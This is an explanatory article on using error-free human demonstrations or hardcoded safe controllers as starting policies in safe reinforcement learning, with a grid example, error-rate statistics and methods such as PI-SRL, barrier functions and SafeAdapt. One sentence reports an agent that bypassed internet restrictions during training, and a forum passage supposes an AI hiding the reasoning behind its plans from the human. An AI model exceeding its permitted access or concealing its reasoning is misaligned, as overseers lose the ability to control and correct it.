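# Human demonstrations as the safe starting policy in reinforcement learning: what is required of them and where they fail

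## Why does reinforcement learning need a safe starting policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the results of its actions. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Nobody tells the agent which action is right, so it has to try actions to find out how good they are. This is harmless in a video game, because a lost game can be restarted. In a car, a surgical robot or a power grid, an untrained agent would try some unacceptable actions, so it needs a safe way of behaving before it starts to learn.

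One answer, which has several versions in the research literature, is to let a human control the system first. The human makes no unacceptable mistakes, a computer records what the human does, and the agent starts from that record instead of from nothing. In simple prototypes, a safe program written by the experimenter can replace the human.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which has five parts, (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the agent tries to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. "Markov" means that T depends only on the current state and action, so a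 state must include everything about the present situation that affects what happens next.

A policy specifies which action an agent takes in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The agent learns by changing its policy in response to rewards. If it always took the action with the best record so far, it would never find out about the others, so it must sometimes explore by taking an action that looks worse or that it knows nothing about. In a common scheme, the agent usually takes the action it estimates to be best but, with some small probability, picks any action at random. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that such schemes make no attempt to avoid danger. Their example is a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

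Now take a cart on a grid of 4 rows and 6 columns.

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | free | free | free | free | free | free |
| Row 2 | free | free | free | free | free | free |
| Row 3 | start | free | ice | ice | free | goal |
| Row 4 | drop | drop | drop | drop | drop | drop |

The state is the square the cart occupies, and the actions are moves of one square up, down, left or right. A move into the outer wall leaves the cart where it is, and a move into the bottom row sends it over the edge. The ice is worse because the cart reaches it intact, then slides over the edge whichever way it moves next.

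The direct route along row 3 would take 5 moves, but it is fatal because the cart reaches the ice on its second move and falls on its third. The best safe route goes up to row 2, across, and down to the goal, and takes 7 moves. A cautious human stays well clear of the ice by going along the top row, which takes 9 moves.

### Errors that must not happen even once

A safety error is an action or outcome that is unacceptable even once, not merely inefficient. The human's 9 moves are two more than necessary, which harms nobody, but a fall would be a safety error. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) calls an action catastrophic if the human overseer deems it "unacceptable under any circumstances", including at the start of training. By this standard, a car may drive slowly while it learns but may never hit a pedestrian.

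Under this definition, a person overseeing the task has to decide which outcomes are forbidden, because the task's formal description doesn't mark them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a more objective test and counts any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, even one on the scale of a serious medical error or the crash of a single robotic vehicle. The two tests mostly agree, but an overseer may forbid some damage that money could repair, or accept a scratch that nobody can undo.

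Ruling out even one catastrophe also changes how performance is measured. In most learning theory, the goal is for the average loss per step to shrink towards zero, and an agent can meet that standard while making any number of serious mistakes, as long as they become rare enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps.

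### Why trial and error comes too late

An agent that starts with no knowledge has to make dangerous mistakes before it can learn to avoid them. In a grid task where one of the four moves from the start square goes over an edge, such an agent has no information to tell the moves apart. If it keeps choosing at random, it falls before it reaches the goal about 97 times in 100. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) notes that random exploration has to visit an undesirable state before it can label the state as undesirable. Saunders and colleagues make the same point about actions, which the agent avoids only after it has tried them or similar ones. Generalising between similar actions reduces the number of errors, but not to zero, because the agent still needs one bad experience to generalise from.

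*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the difficulty to a choice between two untried actions, which it calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell). Now imagine a second world in which the two actions are swapped. Before its first move the agent has no information to distinguish the two worlds, so it must choose with the same probabilities in both. If it takes the first action with probability p, it ends in Hell with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other, so in at least one world the probability is one half or more. A better algorithm cannot lower that bound. A safe starting policy avoids the problem by giving the agent a third action, already known to be tolerable, which it can repeat without ever learning which action leads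 to Heaven.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are guaranteed to eventually behave as well as possible in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. Cohen and colleagues assume that no course of action in the true environment gives near-maximal reward forever. They prove that, for any given event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent at some point permanently loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried.

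The theorem concerns infinite time and a very strong guarantee, so it does not show that any particular robot will wreck itself. It also does not apply to an agent whose designers promise only that it will eventually do as well as a human, and Cohen and colleagues go on to build one. Still, the result shows that the standard of success is odd, because "as good as possible" means as good as possible from the agent's current situation. By that standard, a cart at the bottom of the drop is behaving optimally, since all its moves are equally useless.

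### Why a large penalty is no substitute

The natural engineering response is to penalize the error heavily. The cart task needs such a penalty. Suppose each move earns a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. The best safe route then scores −7 and the cautious one −9, while a cart that drives over the edge on its first move scores −1, the highest score possible. Adding a penalty of, say, 1,000 for a fall ranks the policies in the right order.

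The agent, however, can learn this ranking only through the rewards it receives. Q-learning, a common method, can be slow to do so. It stores one estimate for every pair of state and action and judges a state by its highest estimate. If all estimates start at zero, a first fall from an ice square lowers one of the square's four estimates and leaves the other three unchanged. All four moves have to end in a fall before the square's highest estimate drops below zero, and only then can the estimate for moving onto the ice begin to fall. Raising the penalty from 1,000 to a million doesn't prevent any of these falls.

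In two of their Atari games, Saunders and colleagues set the penalty for a catastrophe above anything the agent could earn in an episode, so causing one was never worthwhile. They still state that an agent trained this way cannot reach zero catastrophes. The difficulty also arises outside toy settings. OpenAI stopped a training run in September 2026 after an agent acted outside its permitted limits, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), although the company said that the reward signal already penalised the behaviour correctly.

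### Knowledge from outside

All of this applies to an agent that learns only from its own actions. The problem is easier if the agent can also learn from other sources. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and could buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. That person needs very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer.

Doing the dangerous part of the learning in a simulator, where every error is reversible, can reduce the need for a safe starting policy. This would be enough for the cart, since a world of 24 squares is easy to simulate accurately. Saunders and colleagues doubted in 2017 that it would help much elsewhere, because people cannot be simulated accurately for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. Amodei and colleagues expected that some exploration in the real world would probably always be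 necessary. Both claims are unproven and depend on how good the simulator is, but they explain why a simulator does not remove the need for a safe way to begin.

García and Fernández go further and argue that, in a high-risk environment, an agent needs some outside knowledge to avoid undesirable situations completely. They sort the ways of supplying it into three classes. The first, initial knowledge, gives the learning algorithm a better place to start. In one system they describe, a human teacher's recorded demonstrations yield a partial table of action values, which then steers the agent's exploration. In the second, deriving a policy from demonstrations, the learner uses the teacher's examples to build a model of the system and works out a policy offline, where mistakes do no damage. In the third, teacher advice, the teacher stays available while the agent learns and suggests actions,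 either on request or unasked. The teacher may be a human or a simple controller, and need not be an expert.

A human demonstration used as a starting policy draws on the first two classes. The survey describes a case close to the no-error version of this idea. The winners of the helicopter task in the 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition started an evolutionary search from neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies, and allowed only slight changes to those policies. The competition scored performance after learning and rewarded safety during learning only indirectly, so the win is weaker evidence for the method than it looks.

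Amodei and colleagues make the proposal in more general terms, suggesting that an agent with recordings of near-optimal expert behaviour may not need to explore at all. Where it still has to learn more, a small set of demonstrations could provide a baseline policy, and the designers could limit how far exploration strays from it. They describe this research direction in a few sentences and do not test it. They also ask for near-optimal demonstrations, which is a different requirement from having no safety errors. The cautious human's 9 moves, for example, are safe but not strictly optimal.

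### Three stages

The proposal fits a simple protocol.

1. The demonstrator is in control. A human, or a hardcoded safe algorithm in the human's place, drives the cart from start to goal, perhaps many times, while a computer records each state and the action taken in it. The agent does nothing yet.
2. At the hand-over, control passes to the agent. Its starting policy comes from the recordings, usually through training it to predict the demonstrator's action in each state.
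3. The agent learns. It acts, receives rewards, explores and changes its policy.

The demonstrator must make no errors in stage 1, but this may not keep the agent safe in the other two stages. Saunders and colleagues expect a policy learned from demonstrations to be much safer than a random one, but they warn that any deviation from the human's behaviour can produce an unsafe action at the hand-over, and that later reinforcement learning can introduce catastrophic behaviour that the human never showed. García and Fernández also judge initialisation alone insufficient, because later exploration leads to states where the agent has no information on how to act.

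The cart example shows how little room an agent may have to explore safely. Suppose the agent copies the top-row route perfectly. While it stays in row 1, no single wrong move can hurt it, so a little random exploration there is harmless. But to save two moves it has to use row 2, where the squares directly below columns 3 and 4 are ice. Letting the agent stray one square from the demonstration would allow it to find this 7-move route, but would also put it a single wrong move from the ice.

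## What does the no-error rule ask of the human?

The no-error rule covers the period before the hand-over, while a human still controls the system. It has three conditions:

1. The human makes no safety errors.
2. The recordings cover every state the agent will reach if it behaves as the human did.
3. The agent can reproduce the human's behaviour from what the recordings contain.

The human does not have to be fast or earn the highest possible reward. In the cart task, even a route that wandered in the top row for 50 moves would satisfy the rule.

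In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) set a requirement close to the no-error rule. Their agent starts from a teacher's policy, which they call baseline behaviour. They assume that the teacher can demonstrate safely, can suggest actions when the agent reaches an unfamiliar state, and performs far from optimally. They chose a suboptimal teacher because the agent could not improve on an optimal one, and because safe but mediocre behaviour is often easier to produce. The no-error rule ends at the hand-over, so they require more of the teacher by also expecting advice after it.

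### Coverage and reproduction

García and Fernández also define "enough coverage" precisely. Their agent stores pairs of states and actions, and a state is known if it lies within a chosen distance of a stored one. The policy built from these pairs is safe if, from any known state, it leads only to other known states and never to an error state. The human's demonstrations can therefore skip most states, as long as the agent never has to enter them.

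The top-row route takes the cart through 10 squares, including the goal, and leaves six safe squares with no recorded action. An agent that copies the route exactly never enters those six. If wind sometimes pushed the cart down a row, it would land on squares where the agent had no example to follow, and the human would have to demonstrate what to do there too.

An agent can't reproduce a human's behavior if the human relies on something the agent cannot detect. Suppose a driver brakes because she hears a siren, but the agent has only cameras and no microphone. The recording then contains a sudden stop with no visible cause. Saunders and colleagues think imitation gives a safe start when the human knows an "easy-to-learn policy" that performs well and avoids dangerous states.

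Owain Evans, one of Saunders's co-authors, puts it more bluntly in his slides *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*: "Imitation learning for initialization only safe if perfect." This follows from his standard of zero catastrophes, not from an experiment. Taken literally, it is too strong, since a cart in the top row survives any single wrong move. An imperfect copy can be safe if the human stays far enough from danger. But García and Fernández found that a copy of a safe helicopter controller still crashed continuously, even though it was built from 600,000 stored cases.

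### Safe without being optimal

Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, separates safety from performance mathematically. Her agent can pass any decision to an advisor, which is another word for a mentor, a human whom the agent can ask to act. She writes the best value attainable from a state s as a series in powers of 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor:

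V(s, γ) = V₀(s) + V₁(s)(1 − γ) + ⋯

V₀ is the best average reward attainable in the long run. A single detour reduces the total reward by a fixed amount, which affects only the terms after V₀ and becomes negligible as γ approaches 1. An action is catastrophic if it lowers V₀, because the agent can then never recover what it has lost.

Kosoy calls an advisor "sane" if it never takes a catastrophic action and always has more than some fixed probability ε of taking a nearly optimal one. With ε at 1%, the advisor could take safe but unproductive actions almost 99% of the time. This requirement is much weaker than the one in her earlier work, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the optimal action had to be the advisor's most likely choice. She requires occasional good actions to guarantee that the agent will eventually perform well, but a safe start only requires the advisor to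 avoid catastrophic ones.

### Why none, and not merely few?

The argument for the rule has three premises: before the hand-over, the agent's only evidence about safety is what the human did; the agent treats whatever the human did as permitted; and some errors cannot be undone. If all three hold, a single bad action in the recordings can become part of the starting policy, and the agent may learn that it was bad only by repeating it.

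The premise about evidence is true of an agent that receives only recorded states and actions, but not of one that also receives a map of the ice, a list of forbidden actions, or the rewards that followed each recorded action.

Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's actions, satisfies the premise about permission. The training does not distinguish wise actions from foolish ones. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe the strictest way to apply this premise, in which the agent takes only actions it has seen the mentor take from the current state. They think this may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment. In a complex environment, the same state rarely recurs, and if the environment changes, an action that was once safe may no longer be. The agent then has to generalise from similar states,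 so a human's error can affect its behaviour in states the human never visited.

The permission premise is also the easiest to avoid. If a recording includes the penalty for a fall, an agent that learns from rewards can learn to avoid falling. A supervisor who notices a bad episode can delete it. The argument therefore applies fully to errors that nobody has noticed or marked, but it does not prove that every error in the demonstrations will make the agent unsafe.

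### The three costs of one error

If the human drives the cart from row 3, column 2 onto the ice even once, the cart is lost, and deleting the recording won't bring it back. This harm would be the same if no agent ever learned from the human.

If the recording stays in the training data, it is also a false example of safe behaviour. The damage depends on how often the human visited that square. If the fatal trip was the only visit, an agent that copies the human faithfully will drive onto the ice every time it gets there. If the human crossed the square 100 times and erred once, an agent that always picks the most common recorded action will ignore the error, but one that copies the human's frequencies will repeat it about once in 100 visits.

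Saunders and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a program to imitate a human's decisions about which of an agent's actions to block. The program failed in the Atari game Road Runner, so they spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among its 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The agent's death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This was a single before-and-after comparison in one game, and the mistakes were in labels rather than demonstrations, but the effect was large for such a small correction.

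A false example can also cancel a formal guarantee. Cohen and Hutter design an agent that, with high probability, will never be the first to cause an event of a given class. Once a mentor has caused the event, the guarantee no longer covers it.

Human errors also lower the standard for judging the agent when "safe" is defined relative to a baseline policy and the human is that baseline. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) defines safety as performing at least as well as a baseline policy, which it distinguishes from avoiding catastrophic states and actions. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) likewise counts a policy as safe if it is guaranteed to improve on the baseline.

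With a reward of −1 per move and a penalty of 1,000 for a fall, a human who falls on 10 trips in 1,000 and otherwise takes the 9-move route averages about −19. An agent that falls on 11 trips in 1,000 and otherwise takes the 7-move route averages about −18, so it counts as a safe improvement although it falls more often than the human. If the human makes no errors, the human's average is −9 and the same agent no longer counts as an improvement. But an agent that takes the 7-move route and falls on 1 trip in 1,000 averages about −8 and still counts as one, so somebody has to count falls separately even when the human makes no errors.

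### Hard cases

A driver who overtakes on a blind bend makes a safety error even if nothing is coming, because the agent will copy the action and may meet another car. If the chance of a collision is 2% each time, an agent that overtakes there 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one collision. Following earlier work, García and Fernández define the risk of a state under a policy as the probability that the policy leads from that state to an error state. This measure fits the example because it doesn't depend on how a single attempt turned out. Careful driving also carries some risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable, and the driver can only guess at the true probability.

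Near misses are harder to classify. Suppose a driver drifts towards a cyclist and steers back in time. The car never left the safe set, which is the set of states from which some way of acting avoids every later safety error. So if the drift was not reckless, the driver technically followed the rule. But the recording contains both the drift and the correction, and an agent that copies them may correct a little later. For the related case where a human blocks an agent's actions, Evans suggests blocking them well before they become dangerous, to leave room for human error. A demonstrator could likewise treat entering a margin around the danger as an error. In the cart task, banning every square that touches the ice would still leave the top-row route open, but if the grid had no top row, the ban would leave no route.

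Some errors become apparent only later. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if changing course just beforehand would prevent it. Losing a point in Pong is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. The safety error is the action that left the safe set, even if nothing looked wrong at the time. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to a critical failure.

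People can at least review demonstrations before the hand-over. Evans notes that offline reviewers can watch frames in reverse order, which helps them trace subtle causes. This works only if the harm has already appeared. A recording of a nurse's shift may show no harm even though a wrong dose will injure the patient a week later. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical treatments, lists two questions to ask of any study that found no harm: how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many patients they studied and for how long. Both questions also apply to demonstrations by a driver or a robot operator.

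Two supervisors may also disagree about what counts as an error, since the definition depends on their judgement. The cautious solution is to forbid whatever either of them forbids. This usually only slows the human down, which the no-error rule allows. It fails if one supervisor forbids hard braking, the other forbids swerving, and a child runs into the road. The supervisors have to settle such conflicts before recording begins, because rejecting a demonstration afterwards cannot undo any harm it caused.

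### How much does an error-free record prove?

Suppose a human has completed n episodes, or full runs of the task, without a safety error. Let p be the chance of an error in each episode. If the episodes are independent, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the harm in question. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the short form, 3/n, for samples of more than 30. The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up.

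| Error-free episodes | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors in 10,000 episodes at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A human with an error rate of 1% would still complete 300 episodes without an error about 5% of the time. An agent that inherited this error rate would make about 100 errors in 10,000 episodes. To bring the 95% upper bound on the agent's expected errors down to one over its working life, the human would have to complete about three error-free episodes for every episode the agent will ever run, which few people would accept as a condition for automating a task.

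The table gives the error rates that a clean record fails to rule out. These are bounds, not estimates, and the human's true error rate may be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, for the side effects of drugs, that the 3/n formula can make an event that nobody has observed look more frequent than it is.

The calculation is too generous in other ways. It assumes independent episodes that resemble the ones to come, but 300 drives along the same dry road are little evidence of how someone drives in snow. It also assumes that nobody picked the demonstrator for having a clean record. If ten drivers each have a 1% chance of error per episode and each complete 300 episodes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one finishes without an error, and an experimenter would choose that driver.

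A traffic researcher similarly admits in Science Serving Society's *How you can reduce your risk* that his crash-free record alone cannot show whether he knows how to avoid a crash or has just been lucky. He puts the chance that a random driver will have at least one crash in 48 years at 98.4%. If the risk is the same every year, about two in three drivers will have no crash in any given five years.

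Counting episodes matters most when there is no other evidence. Anyone with a map of the cart's grid can check the top-row route square by square. If each move always has the same result, that check is stronger evidence than 30,000 successful trips.

### The miles needed to prove a car safe

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the American research organisation RAND, applies the same formula to self-driving cars. Its benchmark is the death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

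Even this assumes that no one dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculate how far a fleet with the benchmark death rate would have to drive before that rate could be measured to within 20%. The measurement would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Less serious harm is easier to study because it is more common. Drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough for a comparison.

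A human demonstrator faces the same difficulty. At 15,000 miles a year, driving 275 million miles would take more than 18,000 years, so no driver's own record can show a death rate as low as the average. Pooling many drivers' records would supply enough miles, but the result would describe the group, not the person the agent copies. Kalra and Paddock also require only a rate no higher than a benchmark, while the no-error rule requires a rate of zero, which no finite number of miles can establish.

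Official records can also make people look safer than they are. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and an estimated 382 including unreported ones. A demonstrator whose record depends on self-reporting could have made twice as many errors as the record shows.

### Can anyone assume such a human?

One objection is that no human meets the first condition. According to Kalra and Paddock, human errors cause more than 90% of crashes in the United States. In her own proposal, Kosoy relaxes the assumption by allowing for "corrupt" states, where neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable. The advisor then has to act sanely only outside those states, but must never enter them. Kosoy still calls the requirement "unrealistic for humans in the real world". She adds that it makes her model unsuitable for studying how AI could prevent catastrophes, because it assumes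 an advisor who can already avoid them all.

In a forum discussion of this approach, a reader asked Kosoy why anyone should assume that an advisor avoids every catastrophic action and sometimes takes an optimal one. The reader argued that such an advisor would have to understand a great deal about how the AI makes decisions, including its model of the world, because this affects which actions are catastrophic.

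Kosoy replied that it might be reasonable to assume sane actions from a human working alone, but not from one working with the AI. Even an AI that acted exactly as the human would have could hide the reasoning behind a half-finished plan, so a human who took over could not continue it. She proposed that the human keep a diary of as much of their reasoning as possible, which the AI would keep up to date as part of imitating the human.

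The reader was not fully satisfied, objecting that an AI might change the world in ways the human does not understand, for instance by starting work on a nuclear reactor. Kosoy answered that the human would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of how reactors work, so the AI would not either. She had no formal analysis of the diary yet, but said she wanted one.

Her reply supports the no-error rule more than it supports her own proposal. The rule requires a human who is safe while working alone, and she defends that part of the assumption. Sharing control partway through a plan becomes a problem only after the hand-over, and only if the human stays on as a mentor. But she gives no evidence that people working alone make no safety errors, and the crash figures suggest that many drivers do.

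Robotics researchers still rely on people for safety. *UniIntervene++* (2026) lets a learning program decide when to intervene and how to correct a robot, but keeps human takeover as an "external safety backstop". It also describes an earlier method, RLIF, that does not assume the human's corrections are near-optimal. RLIF therefore requires less skill from the human, but the no-error rule requires a human who is always safe, not a skilled one, and RLIF does not provide that.

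Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, objects that a capable mentor may be expensive or impractical at scale. He proposes instead an agent with a baseline policy that it learned earlier and that works well on familiar inputs. At each step, the agent either follows this policy or abstains, which means doing nothing. It needs no mentor, but the baseline policy still has to be learned from some source, and abstaining has to be harmless, which it would not be for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

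## When can a hardcoded safe algorithm replace the human?

A program can replace the human if the experimenter can work out which actions are safe in each state. For the cart, this takes a few minutes with the map. In complex tasks nobody can write such a rule, so the substitution works mostly in prototypes.

### Computing the safe set

The experimenter starts from the outcomes that must never happen and works backwards.

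1. Put every unsafe state in a set U.
2. Add every state whose actions all lead into U.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass adds nothing.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that lead to a state outside U.

The remaining states are the safe set. Each has at least one allowed action, because otherwise step 2 would have added that state to U. A controller that takes only allowed actions therefore always has a safe one to take next.

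On the cart grid, U begins with the six squares of the bottom row. The first pass adds the two ice squares, since a cart on the ice falls whichever way it moves. The second pass adds nothing, which leaves a safe set of 16 squares. If the episode ends at the goal, the other 15 squares have 60 moves between them, and step 4 forbids seven:

- down from row 3, columns 1, 2 and 5, into the drop
- right from row 3, column 2, and left from row 3, column 5, onto the ice
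- down from row 2, columns 3 and 4, onto the ice

Any way of choosing among the other 53 moves is safe, including choosing at random, but a cart that moves at random might take a long time to reach the goal. A useful demonstrator also needs a route to the goal, such as up to the top row, across to the last column and down.

Tasks with momentum need more passes. Suppose a car can change its speed by at most 1 per step, then moves that many squares, and must not hit a wall. At speed 4 with 5 free squares ahead, it already cannot avoid a crash. If it brakes as hard as it can, it moves 3 squares, then 2, and reaches the wall still at speed 2. Its next move has to be at least 1 square, so it crashes. With 6 free squares, it would have stopped in time. The first pass adds the state at the wall, the second adds the state before it, and the third adds the state in which the car started to brake.

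### Random outcomes

Suppose that after each move there is a 1% chance of a gust that pushes the cart down one row, unless the cart has already reached the goal. The strictest approach treats an action as unsafe if any of its possible outcomes lies in U. U stays the same, because the cart can always escape upwards, but the number of forbidden moves rises from 7 to 19. The cart may no longer drive into the squares above the ice, where a gust would push it onto the ice. This rules out the 7-move route, and the shortest remaining route takes 9 moves, the same as the cautious human's.

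With stronger wind the strict approach breaks down. If a gust could push the cart down three rows, the first pass would add almost every square to U, including the start. The experimenter then has to calculate how likely an error is, and not merely whether one is possible. Let ρ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. It satisfies

ρ(s) = minₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) ρ(s′)

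where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and ρ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 at the goal. Starting with 0 everywhere else and applying the formula repeatedly gives the answer. This requires the actual transition probabilities, and somebody has to choose an acceptable risk, so the rule is no longer "never".

### PI-SRL: improving on a safe controller

García and Fernández's method, Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning (PI-SRL), requires a safe but mediocre teacher. They used an automatic controller as the teacher in all four of their test tasks, although they note that a human could do the same job.

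PI-SRL first copies the controller. The agent starts with an empty memory. When it reaches a state close to a stored one, it repeats the stored action. Otherwise the controller acts, and the agent stores the new state and action. In the parking and pole-balancing tasks, the agent acted almost entirely from memory after about 50 trials and made no errors during them. In the helicopter task, the controller's help in unfamiliar states made a large difference. The agent flew safely with a memory limited to about 50,000 cases, whereas it had kept crashing when it simply replayed a recording of 600,000 cases.

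The agent then tries to improve by adding random noise to the stored actions and keeping the changes that seem likely to earn more reward. It learns only from episodes that score within 5% of the best so far. The controller still takes over in unfamiliar states.

The amount of noise determines how much the agent improves and how often it fails. In the parking task, the controller took the long way round an obstacle. With a noise level of 0.0009, the agent had no collisions in 500 trials but hardly improved on the controller. With 0.09, it found a shorter route and earned a reward of about 6.1 per trial, against the controller's 4.75, but collided 78.8 times in 500 trials, averaged over 10 runs.

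The pattern was similar in a helicopter simulator and a business simulator. At low and medium noise, the helicopter never crashed in 5,000 episodes and the company never went bankrupt in 100. Near-optimal performance needed high noise, which caused some failures in both. In pole balancing, 126 of the 243 failures at high noise came in the first third of training, before the agent had learned to keep the pole well away from its limits.

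PI-SRL assumes that similar states call for similar actions and that similar actions have similar effects. The cart grid breaks the first assumption. Driving down from row 1, column 3 is safe, but the same move from the square below puts the cart on the ice.

The copied policy was also safe only under the conditions in which the agent had learned it. García and Fernández tripled the random disturbance to the car's steering and turned off exploration. A policy that had never caused a collision now caused them continually, even though the controller was still available. In their later survey, García and Fernández criticise PI-SRL because the agent follows the teacher only after it has left familiar states, which may be too late. In a later version, the agent becomes more likely to follow the teacher as it approaches unfamiliar ones.

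### Control barrier functions: correcting unsafe actions

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, use a hardcoded safe algorithm to correct the agent's actions while it learns. The algorithm relies on a control barrier function, h(s), which measures the margin of safety in state s. It is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. Every action must satisfy

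h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(current state)

where η is a number between 0 and 1. With η at 0.5, a single step can use up at most half of the remaining margin, so the system never leaves the safe set. Suppose, for simplicity, that the margin between two cars is the gap minus 2 metres. At a gap of 6 metres the margin is 4, so the next gap must be at least 4 metres.

At each step the agent proposes an action, and the algorithm makes the smallest correction that satisfies the inequality. It can also choose actions without a proposal from the agent, so it could serve as a demonstrator too.

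The algorithm needs a model of how the system moves, but the model can be inaccurate. A statistical method called a Gaussian process learns the model's error and gives an uncertainty for each estimate, and the algorithm allows for that uncertainty. The safety guarantee therefore holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and is certain only if the model is exact.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, although the model's values for its mass and length were off by 40%. In the other, the fourth car in a line of five had to save fuel while keeping 2 metres from its neighbours. They combined the method with two standard learning algorithms, and neither broke these limits during training. Without the corrections, the same algorithms had collisions in almost all car trials, even late in training.

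These results depend on a valid safe set, which Cheng and colleagues assume somebody has supplied. They acknowledge that this is a significant assumption and that such a set is hard to compute. Two passes over the states are enough for the cart, but a robot arm's positions and speeds are continuous, so there is no finite list of states to go through.

### SafeAdapt: limiting what training can change

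*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) starts with a neural network that already acts safely in one task, then retrains it for a second task in a way that provably keeps it safe in the first.

The experimenter supplies a function that labels an action unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state on the next step. SafeAdapt uses these labels to list the safe actions in every state that has at least one unsafe action. It then finds a range for each of the network's parameters such that any network within those ranges prefers a safe action in every listed state. After each training update, it moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

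The proof uses the total probability the network gives to safe actions. If a state has M safe actions and their total probability is more than M/(1 + M), then the most likely safe action has a probability above 1/(1 + M), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that. The network's most likely action must therefore be safe. With three safe actions, for example, the total has to exceed 3/4.

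The guarantee requires a finite number of states and actions, at least one safe action in every listed state, and a starting network that already passes the test. The agent must also take its first choice every time, which rules out random exploration.

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on two small grids. In Frozen Lake the agent must avoid holes, and in Poisoned Apple it must collect good apples and leave poisoned ones. Each grid has a second task in which the holes or apples are in different places. They compared SafeAdapt with ordinary retraining and with EWC, a method that discourages changes to parameters that mattered in the first task. The table shows averages over 10 runs.

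| Grid and method | Listed states with a safe first choice, first task | Episodes without an error, first task | Reward, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, ordinary retraining | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
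| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

On larger Frozen Lake grids, up to 8 by 8, SafeAdapt kept its perfect safety record in the first task and lost a little performance in the second. The guarantee covers only the first task, so the method does not prevent the agent from falling into a hole that has moved while it learns the second.

The labels also account for only the next step. If the experimenter listed only the drop as unsafe in the cart task, SafeAdapt would label driving onto the ice as safe, because the cart is still intact when it gets there. The ice squares would then have no safe action, which breaks one of the method's assumptions. Computing the safe set first, and labelling every move into U as unsafe, would solve both problems. For future work, Anisimov and colleagues suggest a similar approach in which the labels are derived from a shield, a filter that blocks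 unsafe actions.

### What the substitution gains

A hardcoded demonstrator puts nobody at risk and can drive the cart 30,000 times without anyone having to watch. Restarting it with the same random seed reproduces the demonstrations exactly, so an experimenter can give two learning algorithms identical data. Some driving studies use trained expert policies instead of people for similar reasons.

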